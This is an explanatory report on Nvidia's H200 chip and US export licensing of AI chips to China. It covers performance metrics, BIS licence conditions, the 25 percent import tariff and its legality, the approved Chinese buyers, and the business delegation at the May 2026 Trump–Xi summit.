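# Nvidia's H200 Chips and the Technology Executives at the May 2026 Trump–Xi Summit

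## The H200 chip, US export controls and the road to Beijing

The H200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2024. US export rules barred Nvidia from selling it to China, but on 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales to Chinese buyers in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. US officials began to license sales to particular Chinese companies two months later. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing for a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and took American executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Tim Cook of Apple. By then, no H200 had reached a Chinese customer under the licences. Trump said after the summit that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

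### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time, which is what AI models need. A language model is essentially a list of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights to answer a request. Both mainly involve repeatedly multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding up the results.

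A chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its speed at arithmetic. The model's weights sit in memory next to the processor, and the chip has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them. According to Nvidia, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. That is nearly double the memory of its predecessor, the H100, and 1.4 times the bandwidth.

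A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fills about half of an H200's memory. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes roughly 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Operators recover much of the lost time by serving many users on each pass through the weights, but the chip must then also hold every user's conversation in memory, and space runs short.

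In training, by contrast, the chip works on thousands of tokens in each pass, so processing power becomes the limit. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) uses the same rule of thumb, that memory bandwidth usually limits inference and processing power usually limits training. A chip can be good at one and poor at the other, like the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

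### Between the H20 and Blackwell

The H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. US export rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The table gives TPP for 8-bit calculations and uses the B200 to represent Blackwell.

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
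|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Trillion operations per second (8-bit) | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| TPP | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | 36,000 |

The B200 memory figures are calculated from the totals Nvidia (2026) lists for an eight-chip server. The arithmetic rates come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *B300 vs B200*. Nvidia's page lists twice that rate for the H200 because it assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The fullest source for the H20 is a trade site's summary, Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*. It is a weak source, but its numbers fit the ratio between the H200 and H20 that better sources report. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's.

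The H20 is much slower than the H200 at arithmetic but has more than four fifths of its memory bandwidth, so it is a bad chip for training and a respectable one for inference. The H200 is much closer in speed to Blackwell than to the H20. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, which is about 6.7 times as fast as an H20. Describing the H200 as "one generation behind" is accurate but makes it sound older than it was in practice. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation.

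Comparing single chips also somewhat overstates Blackwell's advantage. Buyers can connect thousands of chips and make up for slower ones by buying more, so performance per dollar is the more relevant measure. The institute estimates that the H200 delivers about 70 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, the top Blackwell chip, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This estimate leaves out Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise and which Hopper chips lack. The institute knew of no leading company that was yet training large models that way.

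### Why the United States restricts these chips

An export control is a rule that forbids companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of Nvidia's chips, but US controls also cover certain advanced chips made in foreign factories, so a shipment can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

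The US government first required export licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI chips, in August 2022. General rules followed on 7 October. The press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) justified them on military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to watch its own citizens. The rules also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, so that Chinese factories could not easily make replacements.

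McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants the controls to stay, describes a broader goal. He says the United States is trying to keep the largest possible lead in AI by denying China the enormous numbers of chips needed to develop and run models at scale. The two goals call for different policies. To keep chips from the Chinese army, the government can vet each buyer and hope the chips are not diverted, but even a sale to a harmless internet company adds to China's total compute (the processing power available to train and run AI models).

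Huang has opposed the controls for years. According to Fortune (2025), he argues that they shut American companies out of the market and encourage Chinese companies to build alternatives.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just inside the limits. It slowed down the A800 and H800 to satisfy the first set of rules, but BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 and began requiring licences for both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

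### From the H20 to the H200, April to December 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China as well. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the requirement this time covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. This closed the gap that had made the H20 useful for inference. For the quarter in which the rule was introduced, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales, a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed.

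The ban lasted about three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that in July, after Huang had lobbied in Washington, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales, and that in August news came that the government would take a 15 percent share. Such a charge on export licences was new, and it was also informal. According to Nvidia's annual report, US officials had an "expectation" that the government would receive 15 percent or more of the revenue, but the government never published a regulation to that effect.

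The arrangement brought in very little money. Nvidia took in about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences, and a 15 percent share of that would be $9 million. The obstacle was now in China rather than the United States. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reported that by late October the Chinese government was discouraging domestic firms from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that the United States had already approved.

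Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The day before, Trump had called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Xi, according to Hunnicutt and Baptista of Reuters. According to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025), Trump told reporters on the plane afterwards that the two leaders had discussed chips, but "we're not talking about the Blackwell." He said China would talk to Nvidia about what it might buy, and the United States would act as a kind of referee. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, added that the American side had concentrated on China's export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers depend on. China agreed under a one-year deal not to impose the new rare-earth controls it had proposed. Trump halved a 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl,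 and announced that he would visit China in April.

In November the administration decided against selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell. That left the H200 as the next option, and Williams reported in *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said late that month that the decision was with Trump. On 8 December, Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that Xi had "responded positively", as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. Blackwell and Rubin, the generation due after it, remained barred from sale to China. The government's share rose from 15 to 25 percent.

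Administration officials regarded this as a compromise, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. They thought selling Blackwell chips would give too much away, while selling nothing would help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, win customers. McGuire disputes that selling nothing would help Huawei, arguing that the company is falling further behind Nvidia and cannot make enough chips to matter. He also points out that the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which Trump had just refused to allow, so it is the better chip by one of the two measures that count. The US had never approved an AI chip this powerful for export to China.

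### The summit of May 2026

The White House had planned the visit for the first week of April 2026 but postponed it because of the war with Iran. Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and held formal talks with Xi at the Great Hall of the People on 14 May. It was the first trip to China by a US president since Trump's own in 2017.

AI chips competed for attention at the summit with Taiwan, Iran and trade. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. Trump had said three days earlier that he would discuss American arms sales to the island. The talks also covered Iran, and both governments wanted oil and gas to keep moving through the Strait of Hormuz. On trade, the Busan truce on tariffs and rare earths had about six months left, and the Americans wanted better access to the Chinese market and less trafficking in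 fentanyl ingredients. AI was a further subject, including possible talks between the two governments about its risks.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the trip from South Korea, where he had held preparatory talks with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Greer came as US Trade Representative. Lutnick ran the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, the office that issues the chip licences. Wang Yi was China's foreign minister and head of the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Bessent, Greer and Wang attended the talks on 14 May.

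The US government had been granting licences since February for "small amounts" of the H200 to specific customers in China, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported in the week after the summit that BIS had recently cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but that the Chinese government had still not formally approved the imports. Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips for data centres to China in the three months to 26 April, compared with $4.6 billion worth in the same quarter of 2025. It had earned no revenue from the H200 licences and told investors it did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

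## How Washington licensed H200 sales and took a 25 percent payment

After Trump's announcement in December 2025, Nvidia still needed a licence for every H200 it sent to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security still reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which, as the law firm Fenwick explains, made refusal almost certain. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, changed this to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.

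Under case-by-case review, BIS can approve or refuse Nvidia's licence applications, and it set a long list of conditions that they must meet. To see how these work, suppose a Chinese internet company wants to buy 75,000 H200s.

### How BIS measures the chip

Nvidia first has to show that the H200 falls below two performance limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The chip's total processing performance must be under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

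To calculate TPP, BIS counts how many times a second, in trillions, a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. It doubles that number, because each step contains two operations, and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

Manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets, so the doubling has already happened. For the 8-bit speeds given earlier, that leaves only the multiplication by eight:

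- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The ratio is about 6.7, the same as the ratio of their speeds. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H200 handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 either way.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200, twice the speed used here, because it counts multiplications that the chip skips. The export rules don't count them. If they did, the H200 would score 31,664, which is above the ceiling. The H20's speed is less certain, but it would have to be twice the figure used here for the chip to exceed the limit Nvidia designed it to stay under.

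Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also requires one for some weaker chips, based on their processing power per unit of chip area. The H20's TPP is about half the 4,800 threshold, and the H200's is about 3.3 times the threshold. The January rule kept the licence requirement, but under it BIS will consider applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that it would previously have expected to refuse.

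The H200 falls well within the band, at about three quarters of both ceilings. BIS probably set the ceilings that high to include the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both ceilings.

### What Nvidia has to certify

To have its application considered on these terms, Nvidia must make nine certifications, several of which protect American customers. It must tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped within the United States. It must also certify that the Chinese order will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

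The rule also caps export volume. The press has reported the cap as 50 percent of US sales, but BIS worded it in two ways. The introduction to the rule limits shipments to China and Macau to "no more than 50% of the total product shipped to customers" for use in the United States. The regulation itself, which is the binding part, counts total processing performance (TPP) instead of chips. The total TPP exported may not exceed "50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to customers" for American use. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the two versions set the same limit for an order of H200s.

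The count covers American sales from the day the chip first went on sale to commercial customers until the date of the application, so the cap is looser for older chips, which have had years of sales. A chip that Nvidia has never sold in the United States gets an allowance of zero. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Together these conditions rule out designing a special model for China, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20.

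Other certifications concern the buyer, and Nvidia has to rely on the buyer for much of what it certifies. Nvidia confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, and not for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It also confirms that the sale involves nobody on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

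The Chinese company has to describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. Many of the likely buyers rent out computing power, and a military laboratory could use an H200 over the internet without owning one. So the buyer has to give Nvidia a list of the remote users it intends to serve that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. Nvidia passes the list to BIS.

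Buyers that rent out computing power must also agree not to transfer the weights of any model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS gives permission. This could be demanding for a company like Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of any model it trained on licensed H200s.

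The value of these promises depends on whether anyone checks them. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it considered appropriate. It did not commit to inspecting data centres in China, and the rule does not require Nvidia to inspect them either. A company that lies to BIS risks penalties under US law, but it is much harder to punish a Chinese buyer that misleads Nvidia about its customers.

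Once the application is complete, BIS and other government agencies decide whether to approve it. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### Through US customs

BIS reviews H200 exports to China case by case only if the chips ship from the United States. Chips sent to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). That includes chips flown directly from Taiwan, where the processors are made. BIS would also presume a refusal if the same internet company wanted its H200s for a data centre in Malaysia.

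The official reason for bringing the chips to the United States is testing. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chip's specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from the batch rather than all 75,000 chips, and must certify that the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of the connections between chips do not exceed what Nvidia declared. This would catch a shipment of Blackwell chips labelled as H200s, but it cannot show where the chips go after they arrive.

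Importing the chips into the country also makes them subject to a tariff. On 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing rule took effect, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). According to EY (2026), the duty applied from 12:01 a.m. on 15 January, on top of any other duties. The government takes its 25 percent payment through this tariff, and the licensing rule does not mention the payment.

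The tariff covers very few chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out two bands. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls near the middle of this band, at 15,832 and 4,800, so the official range supports the TPP calculation above. The second band covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits the MI325X. The H20, the B200 and Nvidia's older H100 are outside both bands. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory.

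Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* notes that the duty exempts chips imported to build up the American technology industry. An American company that imports H200s for a data centre in Texas can avoid the duty, while Nvidia has to pay it on H200s passing through the United States on their way to China.

H200 prices vary from contract to contract, so the cost of the hypothetical order depends on an assumption. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip:

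- 75,000 chips × $30,000 = $2.25 billion
- 25 percent of $2.25 billion = $562.5 million

The government would receive $7,500 for each chip, or about $4.35 billion if Chinese companies bought all of the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026.

Both totals assume that customs officers value the chips at their full selling price, but the customs value may be lower. It normally depends on the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States, which could be less than the Chinese buyer's price if Nvidia brings the chips in before selling them on. With a customs value of $20,000 per chip, the duty on this order would fall to $375 million, about 17 percent of the sale. The US government also normally refunds most of the duty when an importer exports goods again, so the tariff can only raise money from sales to China if the government withholds that refund.

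### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25 percent

Trump and Huang negotiated the rate. Huang described the negotiation to members of two House committees in a closed interview on 1 December 2026, and the committees released the transcript three days later. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang said Trump "started at 50 percent". Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said. *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales* (Wingfield) also reports the 50 percent demand from the transcript.

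Huang countered with the rate Nvidia already had for the H20, which he had persuaded Trump to lower from 20 percent. The final H200 rate was much closer to Huang's number than to Trump's, though judging by how Huang described it, Trump chose the figure and Nvidia accepted it.

Huang said Nvidia would have liked a lower rate, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and estimated that the market the company had left was worth about $100 billion a year. When members asked about Blackwell, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent of those sales as well. Huang has an interest in how the deal looks and was recalling a conversation from a year earlier, but his account of the outcome matches what Trump announced on 8 December 2025.

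### Is the payment legal?

US law forbids the two simplest ways to collect the money, which are taxing the export and charging for the licence. Article I of the Constitution bars any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its power to issue licences, bars it from charging anything for receiving, processing or considering an application.

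The government can charge an exporter for a service, but the Supreme Court has kept that exception narrow. In 1998 it struck down a harbour maintenance tax on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, which had little to do with how much they used the harbour. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's price would have the same problem, and it seems unlikely that BIS could perform a service worth $7,500 on an H200.

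The earlier payment on the H20 had raised legal questions under these rules. In August 2025, an Associated Press story published by Fortune as *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional. Trump explicitly linked the payment to the licence, recalling in The Public's Radio's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* that he told Huang he wanted money for the country "because I'm giving you a release." Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said at the time that the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would operate.

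The government had a better legal argument for the H200 payment. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that these restrictions can include fees. The Commerce Department had been investigating semiconductor imports since April 2025, and the Commerce Secretary sent Trump the report on 22 December. By this argument, Nvidia owes the customs service an ordinary import duty because the chips entered the country, whether or not BIS allows their export.

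The objection about licence fees rests on a law that prohibits charges in connection with an application to BIS. A good reply is that Nvidia would owe the tariff on a taxable H200 even if it had never applied for a licence.

It is a weaker reply to the constitutional objection. Trump announced the 25 percent rate two weeks before he received the report meant to justify a tariff, and according to Huang the two men had reached it by bargaining over sales to China. The tariff applies to the two chips that the government had just agreed to license, and exempts many of those that stay in the United States. Nvidia would have no reason to bring most of the chips destined for China into the country if BIS did not require it. A critic could fairly call this an export tax that the government collects when the chips are imported. A legal commentary published at the time on JD Supra, a site for law firms'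 analysis, said the licensing policy allowed sales "in exchange for a 25% fee".

A court might not agree, because judges have usually given presidents broad discretion under section 232. The question may also never reach a court. Nvidia pays the duty and is the obvious company to challenge it, but it accepted the rate in return for access to a market it badly wanted.

Some objections are about policy and would remain even if the tariff were plainly lawful. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the H20 deal that the government should not be "gambling with our national security to raise revenue." A government that earns $562.5 million from approving an order has a reason to approve it that is unrelated to its safety. The administration regards the money as one of the benefits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips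 to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that the policy would "benefit American taxpayers." Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

### Which companies BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish a set of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

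Newspapers often gave the total without separating the two manufacturers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) has the most detailed breakdown, listing individual buyers. The table combines approvals for a parent company and its subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | On the Pentagon list, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
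| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | Yes |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 | |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | | Yes |
| Other buyers | about 308,000 | | |
| Total | about 580,000 | 300,000 | |

The figure for other buyers is the total minus the amounts for the named buyers. AMD's four approvals add up to 300,000, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia. This is consistent with Cameron's separate report that BIS approved nearly 580,000 H200s. If BIS held all of these to the 50 percent cap, Nvidia must have already shipped at least 1.16 million H200s to customers in the United States.

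The records also suggest that the reported limit on each buyer was real. In May 2026, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* put it at 75,000 chips and calculated that ten buyers could order up to 750,000 in total. None of the named buyers received approval for more than 75,000 Nvidia chips, and three received approval for exactly that number. The limit applied to each manufacturer separately. Tencent and ByteDance each obtained approval for another 75,000 chips from AMD through subsidiaries, for a total of 150,000 each. The maximum of 750,000 was too high for Nvidia, because Baidu and BYD had approval for far fewer chips than the limit.

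*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives a different limit, 100,000 chips per company. Nothing in the published approvals supports this, but James was writing in August, and BIS could have raised the limit after the records end.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials had not been approving everything "willy nilly". The largest buyers were approved for a smaller share. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) puts the applications for Alibaba and its subsidiaries at 948,950 chips and says BIS approved 75,000, or about 8 percent. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), a machine-written story based on the committee's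 documents. That was eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before the new rule. BIS approved 75,000 of those chips too.

The total of 3.4 million may therefore be a poor guide to how strictly officials judged each buyer. An applicant that expects a limit loses nothing by asking for more, and several suppliers may have applied to fill the same order. The evidence suggests that BIS was strict about quantity, but it is less clear how strict it was about buyers.

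Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the US Defense Department's list of companies that it says are tied to China's military. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Counting only the H200, their share was 34 percent. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, McGuire calls it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" went to such companies, and questions whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. His percentage is right, but it refers to chips that BIS had approved, most of which had not shipped.

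The timing also weakens the criticism somewhat. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon list only after BIS had cleared their licences. That does not apply to Tencent, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025. But the list does not itself prohibit exports, and BIS did not make it a ground for refusal in the January rule. Officials had to ask whether a buyer was a military user or would put the chips to military use, which is a narrower question than whether the Pentagon considers the company to have military ties. They could therefore approve Tencent without breaking the rule, but McGuire's criticism is about whether they should have.

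Mast was also concerned about the companies that would help deliver the chips. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called "fake companies" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they had connections to companies under US sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through them, but he said it would be a serious worry if it had. The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved buyer) as "low" in every application. Sellers have an obvious incentive to give that rating, so it is a poor substitute for the government's own investigation.

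The Commerce Department replied that its rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in each decision, and Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up the H200 approvals. Such pressure does not prove that officials ignored the conditions, but it makes the long list of conditions weaker evidence of careful review.

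The records also show that the H200 licences reported during the summit predate it, so they were not a concession made at the talks. On 14 May, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. BIS had dated its summary of the approvals 11 May, two days before Trump arrived. Nvidia told investors that the first licences came in February, so BIS must have approved the sales in the summary between those dates. The number of buyers is also consistent with Reuters's report. The table names five companies with approval for Nvidia chips, and with a limit of 75,000 each, it would take at least five more to account for the remaining 308,000. BIS marked the approvals "Approved, not shipped".

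## The executives who travelled with Trump

Seventeen American companies sent a senior executive to Beijing with Trump. Several, including Nvidia, had problems in China that only the Chinese government could solve. Nvidia had US licences for the H200 but no Chinese approval.

### Seventeen companies

The White House released a list of executives on 11 May, two days before Trump landed. The version published by the news site Semafor has 17 names, including Chuck Robbins of the networking company Cisco but not Jensen Huang. A Cisco spokesperson then told a Politico reporter that Robbins could not go because of the company's earnings, according to Newsquawk's *Politico's Mueller says Seems the list of CEOs a White House official*. The New York Times therefore counted 16 in a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chief executives to accompany Trump to China* (2026). Huang joined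 the next day, which brought the number back to 17, or 18 if Robbins is still counted.

Some later lists, such as the one by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), still include Robbins, probably because they repeat the White House list. Cisco's *Q3FY26 Prepared Remarks* (2026) show him presenting results to investors on the afternoon of 13 May, US time, only hours before the talks in Beijing. He could have done that from Beijing, so a better source is the statement by China's State Council, or cabinet, on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with the delegation. According to MLex's *China's premier meets Apple, Nvidia, Tesla executives during Trump visit* (2026), the statement named 17 companies. These match the White House list, except that Nvidia replaces Cisco. The statement also mentioned the New York Stock Exchange, which the White House had not listed.

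Seven of the companies were in technology: Apple, Coherent, Meta, Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla. Six were in finance: BlackRock, Blackstone, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Mastercard and Visa. Boeing and GE Aerospace make aircraft and engines, Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Cargill trades farm products. All sent their chief executives except Meta, which sent its president, Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser. Trump had taken a larger group, 27 executives, to Beijing in 2017, according to Wong, Ji and Jennings of the South China Morning Post.

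The White House did not publish its criteria for choosing the executives. A person familiar with the planning told Bloomberg that every company already had significant business in China and belonged to an industry on the trip's commercial agenda (*Nvidia's CEO Joins Trump in China With AI in the Spotlight*, Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Semafor's Ben Smith described the companies more loosely as ones that would benefit from "an open door to China". Nvidia's omission was odd under either description.

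### How Huang joined the trip

Huang had told CNBC on 7 May that it would be "a privilege" to go if Trump invited him. When the list came out four days later without his name, Reuters reported that the White House wanted the trip to focus on agriculture and aviation.

Semafor gave another explanation. Huang and Trump had already discussed how Huang's presence might attract unwanted scrutiny, and he would have avoided "awkward conversations" about chip sales by staying at home. Many Republicans in Congress disliked Trump's decision to allow H200 exports, and a House committee had recently advanced a bill that would give lawmakers 30 days to review and block sales of important chips to China. The two explanations are compatible, but the focus on agriculture and aviation cannot be the whole reason, because the White House invited the heads of two other chip companies, Micron and Qualcomm.

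People familiar with the events told Semafor and Bloomberg that on the morning of Tuesday 12 May, Trump saw reports that Huang was not coming, telephoned him and said he wanted him there. Huang flew to Anchorage, Alaska, where Air Force One was due to stop on its way to Beijing, and reporters saw him board that evening. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, said that Huang's schedule had changed and "it just happened to work out." Cheung said he was not aware of any call from Trump before the change.

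Trump then attacked CNBC on social media for reporting that Huang had not been invited and called the story "FAKE NEWS". CNBC replied that Trump had phoned Huang only after its first story ran, according to Mediaite's *Trump Trashes CNBC for ‘FAKE’ Nvidia Snub Scoop*. Its report seems to have been correct when it appeared. The New York Times had also heard from a person familiar with Huang's plans that he was not invited.

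While Huang was off the list, several Wall Street analysts told Reuters that a meaningful announcement on AI chips had become less likely, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang skips Trump’s China business delegation*. Semafor quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who told Bloomberg that Huang's absence was a sign that American chip makers had little to discuss with Beijing.

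A day later, there was new hope in China that Nvidia might finally sell the chips there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia’s Huang joins Trump’s China trip, spurring hopes for H200 deal*. Nvidia's shares rose 2.2 percent before the New York market opened. In Hong Kong, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu rose sharply, which the fund manager Jian Shi Cortesi attributed to better odds that Chinese companies would get Nvidia's chips. A former Taiwanese legislator told Semafor that Trump wanted Huang at the table as a "bargaining chip".

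These readings treated the guest list as a considered signal about chip policy. If the account of the telephone call is right, Trump changed his mind mainly because of news coverage, and the change revealed little about what Beijing would do. Investors had some reason for optimism because Huang could now make his case in person, but Nvidia still lacked China's approval.

Huang and Musk flew to Beijing on the president's plane. John Owen, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, said in CBS News' *Why are so many U.S. CEOs in China with Trump* that such a seat was very valuable, "but the potential for corruption is also present." The flight shows why Owen might worry, because it gave Huang hours with a president whose officials were deciding how many Nvidia chips could go to China.

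### In the Great Hall of the People

Before landing, Trump promised that his "very first request" to Xi would be to "open up" China to the executives' companies. On 14 May he brought them into the official talks at the Great Hall of the People. *Xi meets U.S. entrepreneurs accompanying Trump on China visit* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Trump introduced them to Xi one by one, while the state newspaper China Daily (2026) reports that he asked them to introduce themselves. Xi told them that China's door would open wider and that American companies would have better prospects there.

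Li met the executives separately that afternoon. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier meets representatives of U.S. business community* (2026), he promised to listen to foreign companies' concerns and help solve their problems. He also called a stable and open policy environment China's "long-standing and unwavering commitment", which implies he was not announcing a change.

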